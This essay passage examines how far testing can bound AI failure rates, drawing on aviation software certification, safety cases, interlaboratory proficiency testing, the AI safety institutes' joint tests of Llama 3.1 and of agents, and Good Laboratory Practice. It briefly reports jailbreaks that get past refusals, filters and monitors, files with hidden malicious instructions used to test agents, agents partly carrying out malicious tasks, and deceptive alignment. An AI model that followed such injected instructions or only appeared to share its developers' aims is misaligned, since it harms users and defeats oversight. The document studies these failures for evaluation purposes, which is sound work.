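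*Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes that regulators replace the single verdict with a continuous compliance signal from a system in use. Small language models would judge compliance, and the signal would include their uncertainty. In the paper's trial on 49 cases that people had annotated, the best of four small models agreed with the annotations 69.1% of the time and the worst 51.5%. No model was best on every regulatory criterion, so the paper proposes a specialised judge for each. Larger models might well do better. Continuous monitoring would catch changes that happen after a certificate is issued, but a regulator would still have to decide how bad a reading must be to take the system off the market, and how certain that reading must be.

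## Statistical theory: how rare a failure testing can rule out

Suppose the invented model had completed none of its 150 dangerous tasks. The formula for the standard uncertainty then gives √(0 × 1/150), which is zero, even though 150 clean tests don't prove that the model can never do harm. When no test produces a failure, statisticians instead calculate an upper limit on how often the system could still be failing, where a failure is any outcome that the requirement forbids.

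If the system fails each test with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 150 tasks with no failures, the bound is 2%, so a model that completes one dangerous task in fifty would still have about a 5% chance of completing none of the 150.

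| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3.0 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours (about 540,000 years) |

The tester has to choose a column in advance. Someone who plans 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure and extends the run to 4,740 has given a bad system two chances to pass, and the consumer's risk at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails at a third of the permitted rate still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. To have a 95% chance of no failures, its failure rate would have to be nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

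Running three thousand short prompts costs an AI developer very little. Running three million is probably affordable too, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once, but somebody has to judge the answers. An automated judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would send about 30,000 of them to human experts. If it also missed a quarter of the real failures, the tester would need 4 million clean results instead of 3 million to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Even that rate may be too high, because a model that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail about a hundred times a day.

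### Why nobody can test software to one in a billion

Aviation's figure comes from the requirement that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines this as not anticipated during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) shows how to convert this definition into a number. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, each failure can have a rate of only about one in a billion per hour.

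*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, works out what such a figure means for software. Software doesn't wear out, so any fault is present from the start. It fails at unpredictable times only because its inputs are unpredictable. If each input has probability p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive each hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is the same arithmetic as above. The paper uses a stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of these systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

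Engineers had hoped to avoid this by removing bugs one at a time, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of debugging. The extrapolated line reached the required level for every program, but just finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

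Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably miss it.

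The same objection applies when an AI company multiplies the failure rates of a model's refusals, a filter behind them, and a monitor behind the filter. A request in an obscure language might get past all three for the same reason.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a program runs without failure. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ failure-free hours should put the probability of another t at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has even odds of lasting another 1,000, and even odds of lasting another billion would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. An observer who needs even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe the odds are close to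 even before the test begins.

The observer might try to base that belief on the developer's record. If the observer again starts with no opinion, and a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, the probability that it will do so next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next program will not be reliable enough. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new program resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones succeeded.

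Littlewood and Strigini still considered such strict requirements meaningful. Even at one failure in a billion hours, a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure, so the requirement is not excessive. They objected that engineers were using complex software where this requirement applied, with no way to show that the software met it.

### DO-178C: evidence about how the software was made

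Aviation kept the numerical target for the aircraft but did not ask software makers to prove it by testing. The industry's guidance for aircraft software, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013 (Holloway 2015, *Explicate '78*). It offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

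DO-178C requires evidence about how the software was developed. Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, counts five software levels and 71 objectives. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives. All of them applied at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, while 57 applied at level C and 28 at level D. Developers have to write down requirements, trace each one through to code and tests, and control every change. People outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. At level A, tests derived from the requirements must also thoroughly exercise the code's branches, which exposes code that no requirement called for.

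Rushby noticed something odd about this arrangement. The aircraft-level requirements are failure rates, whereas the software objectives concern correctness, and more dangerous software simply has to meet more of them. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower failure rate? He takes his answer from earlier work by Bertolini, Strigini and Littlewood. The evidence supports a claim that the software may be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Then:

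P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators set the first factor, the probability that the software is imperfect, to 1. They typically require enough random testing to show that the second, the probability that imperfect software fails, is below one in a thousand. Aircraft certifiers set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on the first. Rushby doubts that DO-178B makes imperfection as unlikely as one in a billion. From the incidents on record, he guesses that the actual failure rate is about one in 10 million hours, or worse. He thinks DO-178B reduces the chance of imperfection to perhaps one in ten thousand, and that ordinary flight testing, for which developers claim no credit, would account for the rest of the observed reliability.

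When Rushby wrote, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nobody had attributed a passenger crash to software error. The MAX's software met its specification, and Rushby had already noted that practically all the flight-software failures he knew of came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. He credited aviation's good record partly to experienced companies, a safety culture and slow change in aircraft design. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, also acknowledge that record but find that little is known about whether such software standards work.

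An AI developer can document its data, training runs and reviews, but it can't trace a requirement such as "gives no help with nerve agents" to particular lines of code, because nobody wrote the behaviour line by line. The developer is therefore in a position close to that of the nuclear industry, where software is presumed imperfect and most of the evidence for its safety has to come from testing. The nuclear industry requires only modest reliability from such software. Littlewood and Strigini report UK guidelines under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and plants have separate protection for when it does fail. Similar protection against AI failures would have to be outside the model, for instance at the laboratory that receives an order for dangerous DNA.

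### What attackers and updates do to the bound

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from real use, and that the system stays the same. A careless tester can violate the first assumption by making 3,000 prompts from rewordings of 100. If all the rewordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, the tester has run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Attackers also make failures dependent, and the tester can't fix this. They learn from each attempt, and when one posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of others copy it, so failures arrive in bursts. Updates can make results dependent in a different way. If a developer trains a model on the prompts it failed and then reruns them, the model may pass because it has learned those prompts.

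Attackers and updates make representative testing even harder. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets a weapon recipe out of a model. Three million prompts drawn at random from ordinary use would almost certainly miss it, and the tester would correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. But an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds every time. Aviation's figures don't cover deliberate attacks either, since the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events in its analysis. Updates can also change how people use a model. Once it can browse the web or run code, people bring it new tasks that last year's prompts don't represent.

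A tester can still bound the success rate by counting attackers instead of prompts. If 300 skilled people, each with a day and a fixed budget, all fail to break a model, the upper bound on the success rate for such people is 1%. This result is useful but expensive to get, and a 1% success rate would still allow dozens of successes if a few thousand such people tried.

Strictly speaking, an update resets the count of failure-free operation to zero. The new version is often nearly the same as the old one, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the program. The only solution they could suggest was another long run without failures. The makers of many AI products may not know that they need to start a new run. Lee, Zhu and colleagues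 (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that applications often depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

### A certificate with a failure rate on it

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want AI regulators to use failure rates anyway. They propose certifying systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain, ε, that describes the input variations the system must tolerate. Then a statistical tool calculates an upper bound on the failure rate within that domain, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The tool needs no access to the system's internals. The developer must repeat the second stage after a material update or a change of use.

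The tool, RoMA, starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many randomly disturbed copies, adding glare or noise within the limits of ε, and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each copy. If these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the tool can calculate how often they would exceed a set threshold. If they don't, it transforms them mathematically and checks again. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats the procedure on a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

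The normal distribution lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures that did not occur in testing. The zero-failure bound uses only the fact that each test passed, while RoMA also uses the margin by which it passed and extrapolates from those margins. This draws more information from the tests, but it is the kind of extrapolation that Butler and Finelli distrusted.

Levy and Perl report two checks of RoMA against exact answers. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 neurons, RoMA came within 1% of the true probabilities in under 16 minutes, while the exact method needed hours and exceeded its 24-hour limit on slightly larger networks. For language models, they swapped single characters at random to imitate typing errors. The confidence values frequently failed the test for normality, even after the transformation, but RoMA's robustness estimates of 94.44% and 93.94%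 were still close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. However, these models failed on about 6% of the disturbed inputs, so the check gives little evidence of how accurate RoMA would be for failure rates near one in a million.

Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost when the values are not normally distributed. They suggest either exhaustive counting, which is impractical for large models, or changing the domain, for instance from typing errors to substitutions of words with similar meanings, where the values are usually normally distributed. Changing the domain is mathematically sound, but it means choosing what to certify based on where the statistics work, and people will still make typing errors that the new guarantee does not cover.

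The margin δ in gRoMA is also a problem because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for data of any shape but needs very large samples. At 99% confidence, the standard formula requires ln(100)/(2δ²) inputs, which is 2.3 million for a δ of one in a thousand. For a δ of one in a billion, it requires 2.3 billion billion, even if every input gets a perfect score, whereas the plain zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could cause systems that are safe enough to fail. Their example, an automatic emergency brake, sets δ at one in a billion per hour but includes no measured results, so it doesn't show that anyone could issue such a certificate.

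They also exclude deliberate attack. RoMA treats failures as random accidents, as aviation does, and random sampling can miss a narrow region of inputs where the system fails badly. This omission may be acceptable for a brake if somebody else handles security, but attack is most of the problem for a model that might help build a weapon. The best part of the proposal for frontier AI is probably the first stage, because it would make a public authority write down a failure rate before the developer sees the results.

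### Safety cases

Certifiers who can't rely on one number can instead ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the reasoning that connects each one to test results, design records or other evidence. A reviewer can then challenge any step. Under a standard such as DO-178C, by contrast, the committee that chose the objectives did the reasoning and, Rushby complains, generally didn't record it.

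A safety case can also rest on claims that aren't failure rates. In inability arguments, which are common for frontier AI, developers argue that the model cannot do a dangerous task at all. This claim resembles the claim that aircraft software is perfect. If the inability claim is true, an attacker will fail even after a million attempts. The difficulty is in showing that it is true, because the evidence is only as good as the testers' attempts to elicit the capability.

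Combining several kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini judged that a good development history and a long test without failures should together make an observer more confident in a program than either would alone, but not dramatically so. A safety case can also have serious flaws that are not obvious. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

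Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition, think the AI version has lost much of what made the original useful. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Writers on frontier AI mostly describe a document that a developer produces after training to argue that a system can be released because tests found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. They also find gaps in the reasoning in AI safety cases. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

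Their example covers help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For weapons, the developer would start from the fact that the training data contain relevant knowledge that nobody can fully remove. It would then record what training on human feedback achieves, which guardrails deal with the requests that still get through, and who accepts the remaining risk.

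Lee and colleagues wrote before this criticism appeared, but in effect they argue the other side. In their view, classical safety cases depend on engineers who specify a system's behaviour and then build it. Developers of large AI models discover many capabilities only after training and often have no agreed correct answer to test against, and the model may change after the safety case is complete. The main evidence therefore comes from after training. They propose versioned safety cases, linked to live monitoring, that developers revise whenever a test reveals something new.

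The two papers agree that a safety case should continue after release, but they differ over how much a developer can know before the model exists. Lee and colleagues seem right that no design document will reveal what a large model can do. But some early decisions provide evidence that later tests can't. For example, if a developer removes most of the material on nerve agents from the training data, a reviewer has another reason, besides the testers' failure to find that knowledge, to believe the model lacks it. The reviewer would still want the tests, since the filter may have missed something.

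## Comparisons between laboratories running the same test

A laboratory cannot find its own bias by repeating a test, and AI testers cannot learn from rerunning an evaluation that their prompts don't suit a model. Regulated industries check for such bias by sending the same sample to many laboratories. If results vary more between laboratories than between repeat tests within each laboratory, some difference between the laboratories is affecting the results.

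ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, describes this with a simple model. A result y has three parts:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the general average for the sample, B is the bias of the particular laboratory, and e is the random error of the particular measurement. B stays the same while one laboratory repeats the test, but it varies from one laboratory to the next. If B and e are independent, their variances add:

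σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

The reproducibility variance σ_R² is the sum of the between-laboratory variance σ_L² and the repeatability variance σ_r². Suppose kettle temperature readings have a standard deviation of 1 degree within a laboratory and 2 degrees between laboratories. Then σ_R is √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 degrees. Averaging 100 readings cuts a laboratory's random error to 0.1 degrees but does not reduce the 2-degree variation between laboratories. Under ISO 5725, single results from two laboratories testing the same kettle should differ by less than 2.8σ_R, here 6.3 degrees, 95% of the time.

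To estimate these variances, organisers commonly have eight to fifteen laboratories follow the same written method. In 1980 William Horwitz and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration compiled more than 150 studies of this kind from chemistry. The scatter between laboratories depended mostly on concentration and surprisingly little on the substance or the method. The reproducibility standard deviation was about 2% of the measured value for a pure substance and doubled with every hundredfold dilution, reaching 16% at one part per million and about 45% at one part per billion. Later studies found less scatter than this at the lowest concentrations.

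The scatter within a single laboratory was typically half to two-thirds as large as the scatter between laboratories. At a concentration of one part per million, that means 8% to 11%, so by the ISO formula the laboratories' biases contributed 12% to 14%. A chemist who quoted only the scatter of her own repeat measurements would have understated the uncertainty by a third to a half.

### Proficiency testing

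Horwitz's studies tested methods. Proficiency testing uses a similar design to test the laboratories themselves. An organiser prepares a batch of samples, checks that they are uniform and stable, and sends them to laboratories that don't know the answer. Each laboratory treats its sample as it would a customer's and reports a result x. The organiser then calculates a score:

z = (x − X)/σ

X is the assigned value, which may come from the recipe for the sample, from a reference laboratory or from the participants' consensus. The organiser sets σ to the spread that is acceptable for the purpose. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score below −3 or above 3 requires action, and anything in between is a warning. If a food sample contains 1.0 mg of lead per kilogram and σ is Horwitz's 16%, a laboratory that reports 1.4 mg gets a z of 2.5, which is a warning, and one that reports 1.5 mg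 gets 3.1, which requires action.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable schemes exist, and accreditation bodies check the scores. A laboratory that fails has to find the cause, correct it and consider whether earlier customers received wrong results. If it keeps failing, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation for that test. The rules for US clinical laboratories are stricter. A laboratory that fails two out of three consecutive rounds of comparison can lose the right to run the test, and one that deliberately sends its comparison samples to another laboratory for analysis can lose its whole certificate for at least a year.

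### The 2024 pilot on Llama 3.1

In the nearest AI equivalent, government AI safety institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same public benchmarks on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, in October and November 2024. They did so on behalf of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten government bodies. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents the work as a proof of concept for joint testing. The benchmarks had little to do with danger, and the institutes knew that two of them were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. These were GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions that cannot be answered from the given passage.

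| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD 2.0 score (F1, %) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first score on GSM8K was 89.9%, 6.5 points below the American one, even though both institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A tight limit can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. After the teams aligned their extraction methods and limits, Singapore's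 score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation between the three institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. If Singapore had tested alone, it would probably have reported 89.9%, and repeating the test would have produced a similar score.

On SQuAD 2.0 the teams chose different prompts on purpose to see how much the choice mattered. The US team spent extra time optimising its prompt and scored 9.4 points more than the UK team. The average of the three scores is 77.8, and their standard deviation is

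√[((−0.3)² + (−4.5)² + 4.9²)/2] ≈ 4.7 points

That is 12 to 16 times the stated errors of 0.4 and 0.3 (Singapore gave none). The stated errors are about what the usual formula gives for benchmarks of this size (GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions and SQuAD 2.0's public one has 11,873), so they seem to describe how much the score would change with a different draw of questions. All three institutes appear to have used the same questions. If they did, that source of error can't explain any of the gap between their scores.

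Three laboratories are too few to estimate the spread precisely. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation of 4.7 from three results is about 2.5 to 30. The teams did not follow one method, so the 4.7 is not a reproducibility standard deviation in ISO's sense. It is closer to the spread a regulator might get by asking for a score and letting each assessor choose the prompt. That situation is realistic, since NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still work without a uniform set of rules.

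A spread of this size would matter for a decision. In the invented example, a model scored 16% on dangerous tasks against a limit of 20%, with an uncertainty of 3 points and a 91% probability of conforming. Including the 4.7-point spread between laboratories raises the uncertainty to √(3² + 4.7²), or 5.6 points, and lowers the probability to 76%. The pilot provides no evidence that the spread would be the same for dangerous tasks. It could well be larger, because results on such tasks depend more on the laboratory's skill.

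### The exercise on agents

The Network's next exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task in many steps. The Network published results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and a long report followed in January 2026. That report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyberattacks.

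The fraud and leakage strand compared graders more than laboratories, because Singapore ran the main tests while other institutes translated the material and graded the agents' behaviour in their own languages. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but had the agent read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The agents ran with minimal guardrails. The larger model behaved acceptably in 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%.

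Two other language models also graded every run, and Seah and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The statistical uncertainty of a 46% score on 156 tasks is about 4 percentage points. The judges' mistakes partly cancel, but the judges were usually too lenient. This often happened when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for partial compliance, but some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. In Mandarin both judges were stricter than the humans, so no single correction would work for every language.

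The human verdicts aren't a reliable reference either. Graders could reasonably differ over whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without anonymising it. Some annotators gave a pass or a fail to cases that others marked as impossible to assess. The report also gives two figures for the larger model's English pass rate, 57% in the Canadian team's appendix and 60% in the French team's.

The Canadian team also found a problem that better grading would not solve. On harmless tasks, including those with a hidden attack, both models passed more often in Farsi than in English. The team attributed this to the models being worse at following the injected instructions and operating the tools in Farsi, rather than to their being safer. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

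### Settings and faulty environments

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU's AI Office and Australia's team ran the tests for the cybersecurity strand. They tested two open models, which the report calls E and F, on challenges in which an agent must find a hidden string by decoding files or exploiting a weakness. The Cybench benchmark has 40 professional-level tasks, and the Intercode benchmark has 79 that proved much easier. All three began with the same baseline settings, then each varied different ones.

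| Setting varied | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per task, up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removal of one tool | No significant effect, since agents found workarounds |
| Temperature, which controls randomness | One model did worse at high values, the other barely changed |

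The token limit caps how much text an agent can process and produce. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of a larger budget, so the first result should not be used to set a limit for today's models. Repeated attempts mattered for individual tasks. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E had similarly mixed results on 39.

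Two laboratories could both set the temperature to 1.0 and still be running different tests if their other sampling settings differed. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was less sensitive, probably because two other sampling settings already limited which words it could produce. (The report's summary of key findings swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.)

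The more worrying result is that faults in the test environments caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In one task, which neither model solved in ten attempts, an agent couldn't download a file from the internet, although the researchers could open it in an ordinary browser. In another, four out of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues think stronger models could have worked around many of the faults, so the success rates may be too low.

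Comparing laboratories would not necessarily reveal a faulty task, because every laboratory that uses it will see the same failure. Organisers of proficiency tests in chemistry check their samples before sending them out. The AI equivalent would be to have someone solve every task in the actual test environment first.

None of this gives a value for σ_L. The published results compare models, benchmarks and settings, but don't show how far the three bodies' baseline scores differed. That difference would have been useful to know, because the baseline was the part of the exercise where all three were supposed to do the same thing.

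### What the institutes have agreed

In December 2025 members of the Network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met industry representatives in San Diego. In February 2026 NIST announced the resulting list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. NIST called the consensus preliminary and said it reflected many of the ideas in the agency's draft, AI 800-2.

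That draft covers agents as well as language models. Besides error bars and carefully limited claims, it asks evaluators to decide what to measure before selecting a benchmark, design a protocol that allows fair comparison between models, look for bugs and share the details of the test. As the Princeton *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out, the draft recognises that the statistics may leave out the prompt format and the conditions in which the task runs, although both can shift the result. In ISO's model, both contribute to B.

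The Princeton researchers want evaluators to vary such conditions deliberately. They ran each task five times, reworded instructions without changing their meaning, rearranged data and introduced technical faults. Agents often coped well with genuine faults, such as a service that timed out, but failed when the same request was reworded. A laboratory that does this can estimate part of the between-laboratory spread on its own. But it can try only the variations it thinks of, and a team may not think to vary answer extraction, which caused trouble in the pilot.

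NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The Network's guidance in July still cited the January draft. In November NIST published a related draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and will take comments on it until 22 February. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term also used in the new name of the NIST centre responsible for AI standards, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Both drafts are voluntary guidance.

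The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators always grade different models' answers by the same criteria, but its advice on prompts and settings depends on the aim of the test. To compare how models respond to a particular prompt, evaluators should keep it the same, but to find out what a model can do, they may need to adapt the prompt to it. To avoid tuning a prompt to the test itself, they should refine it on perhaps 70% to 80% of the questions and report the score on the rest. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much effort to put into tuning, which was the main difference between the American and British tests on SQuAD 2.0.

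The guidance also suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This can catch a badly configured model, but an outside team that stops looking for errors once its results match the developer's will tend to reproduce the developer's errors. Most importantly for frontier AI, the guidance does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies or tests of how a model tends to behave, and many safety claims depend on those tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will give particular attention to agents next.

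### How far this is from proficiency testing

Giving every laboratory the same test item should be easier in AI than in chemistry. A chemist has to mix a sample thoroughly, and it may decay in the post, whereas an organiser can send every laboratory an identical copy of an open model. The copies may still behave differently if laboratories compress the model or run it on different software. With a closed model, the developer would have to keep one version unchanged for the whole round.

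Choosing the assigned value is a bigger problem. Chemists can often use the participants' consensus because errors in both directions are plausible. When AI evaluators look for a dangerous capability, weak elicitation makes most errors underestimates, so the average is probably too low. On SQuAD 2.0, the US team was the furthest above the average because it had worked hardest on its prompt. A scheme that scored laboratories by their distance from the consensus would penalise the best testers and might encourage them to try less hard. It would be better to compare each laboratory with the highest result that others could verify, after checking that the model hadn't found the answers by cheating. A model with a known, planted ability would be better still, if researchers can make one that resembles a real case.

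The exercises were also too cooperative to show how competent each institute was. The pilot's technical experts met weekly and debugged their code together. This is a good way to develop a method, but a clinical laboratory that worked on its proficiency samples with another laboratory would face serious penalties. An exercise can both develop a method and test competence if each team submits its result before seeing anyone else's and joint debugging starts afterwards. The pilot's participants discussed a similar measure, registering their methods before future tests.

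Accredited schemes also repeat the same kind of test, so each laboratory builds up a record over several rounds. The Network has instead moved from school mathematics to languages to agents, with different models and tasks each time. The participating institutes could not fail and had no accreditation to lose. The participants have been government institutes and their research partners, whereas developers and private evaluators produce much of the evidence behind safety claims.

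NIST already has part of what a proficiency scheme would need in its programme of hidden test data, which MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes as open to any organisation that accepts its rules. That programme compares models using the same tester. A proficiency scheme would compare testers by giving a dozen teams the same fixed model and written objective, then publishing how much their results differed.

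## Records and disclosure: what others need to repeat a safety test

Chemical regulators who doubt a long-term toxicity study check the laboratory's records. Having a dozen other laboratories repeat the study would be impractical, because each repeat would mean feeding a chemical to rats for two years. The rules that make these checks possible, Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), were created in response to a fraud.

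### Good Laboratory Practice

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Illinois, did more than a third of the toxicology testing at private American laboratories. One of its assistants later testified that his supervisor had made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats. Staff also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. When Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, objected to a draft that linked one of its chemicals to tumours, IBT changed the wording so that the chemical did not appear to cause cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found inconsistent data in 1976, and a court convicted three men of fraud in 1983.

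Other laboratories besides IBT were at fault. FDA traces its GLP rules to 1970s inspections that found some laboratories' safety studies fell short of acceptable practice. The rules took effect in June 1979, according to *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training page from RQA, an association of quality-assurance professionals.

Under good laboratory practice (GLP), the scientist in charge signs a study plan before the work begins and has to justify, sign and date any later change. Staff record each observation as they make it, with their initials and the date, and any correction must leave the original entry readable. Quality-assurance staff who do not work on the study inspect it and check the final report against the raw data. The laboratory then archives the plan, the data and the report. The OECD (2015), which issues the international version of these rules, explains that government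 inspectors visit laboratories periodically and can audit a study long after it has ended.

An inspector can pick a body weight from a table in the report and ask for the original entry, the initials of whoever weighed the rat, and the calibration record of the balance. IBT's invented weights had no such entries. The inspector can also compare the number of animals delivered with the number examined at the end, and compare the report with the plan to see whether the laboratory shortened the study or dropped an unwelcome measurement. A laboratory can still forge raw data, but it has to forge consistent entries by several people over many months.

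These records also let countries accept one another's studies. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which dates from 1981, a country cannot ask for a study to be repeated if it was done elsewhere in the system to GLP and the OECD's test guidelines. The country can still interpret the results differently, require further tests if it needs more information, and keep the product off its market. Governments also check one another's inspectors about every ten years, when two or three people from other countries' programmes watch an inspection from start to finish. The OECD says the system covers its 38 members and seven other countries, and estimates that it saves about €309 million a year.

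Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers how a laboratory works and leaves the choice of scientific method to others, so a perfectly recorded study can still use too few animals. ENSSER, a network of scientists that campaigns on environmental risks, objects that GLP doesn't guarantee scientific quality and that the laboratories still work for the companies whose products they test. It cites the fraud at Craven Labs in the 1990s, when the American rules were already more than ten years old. An audit also can't find the bias that comparisons between laboratories reveal, because a laboratory can honestly record the results of a badly chosen method.

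### What AI companies publish

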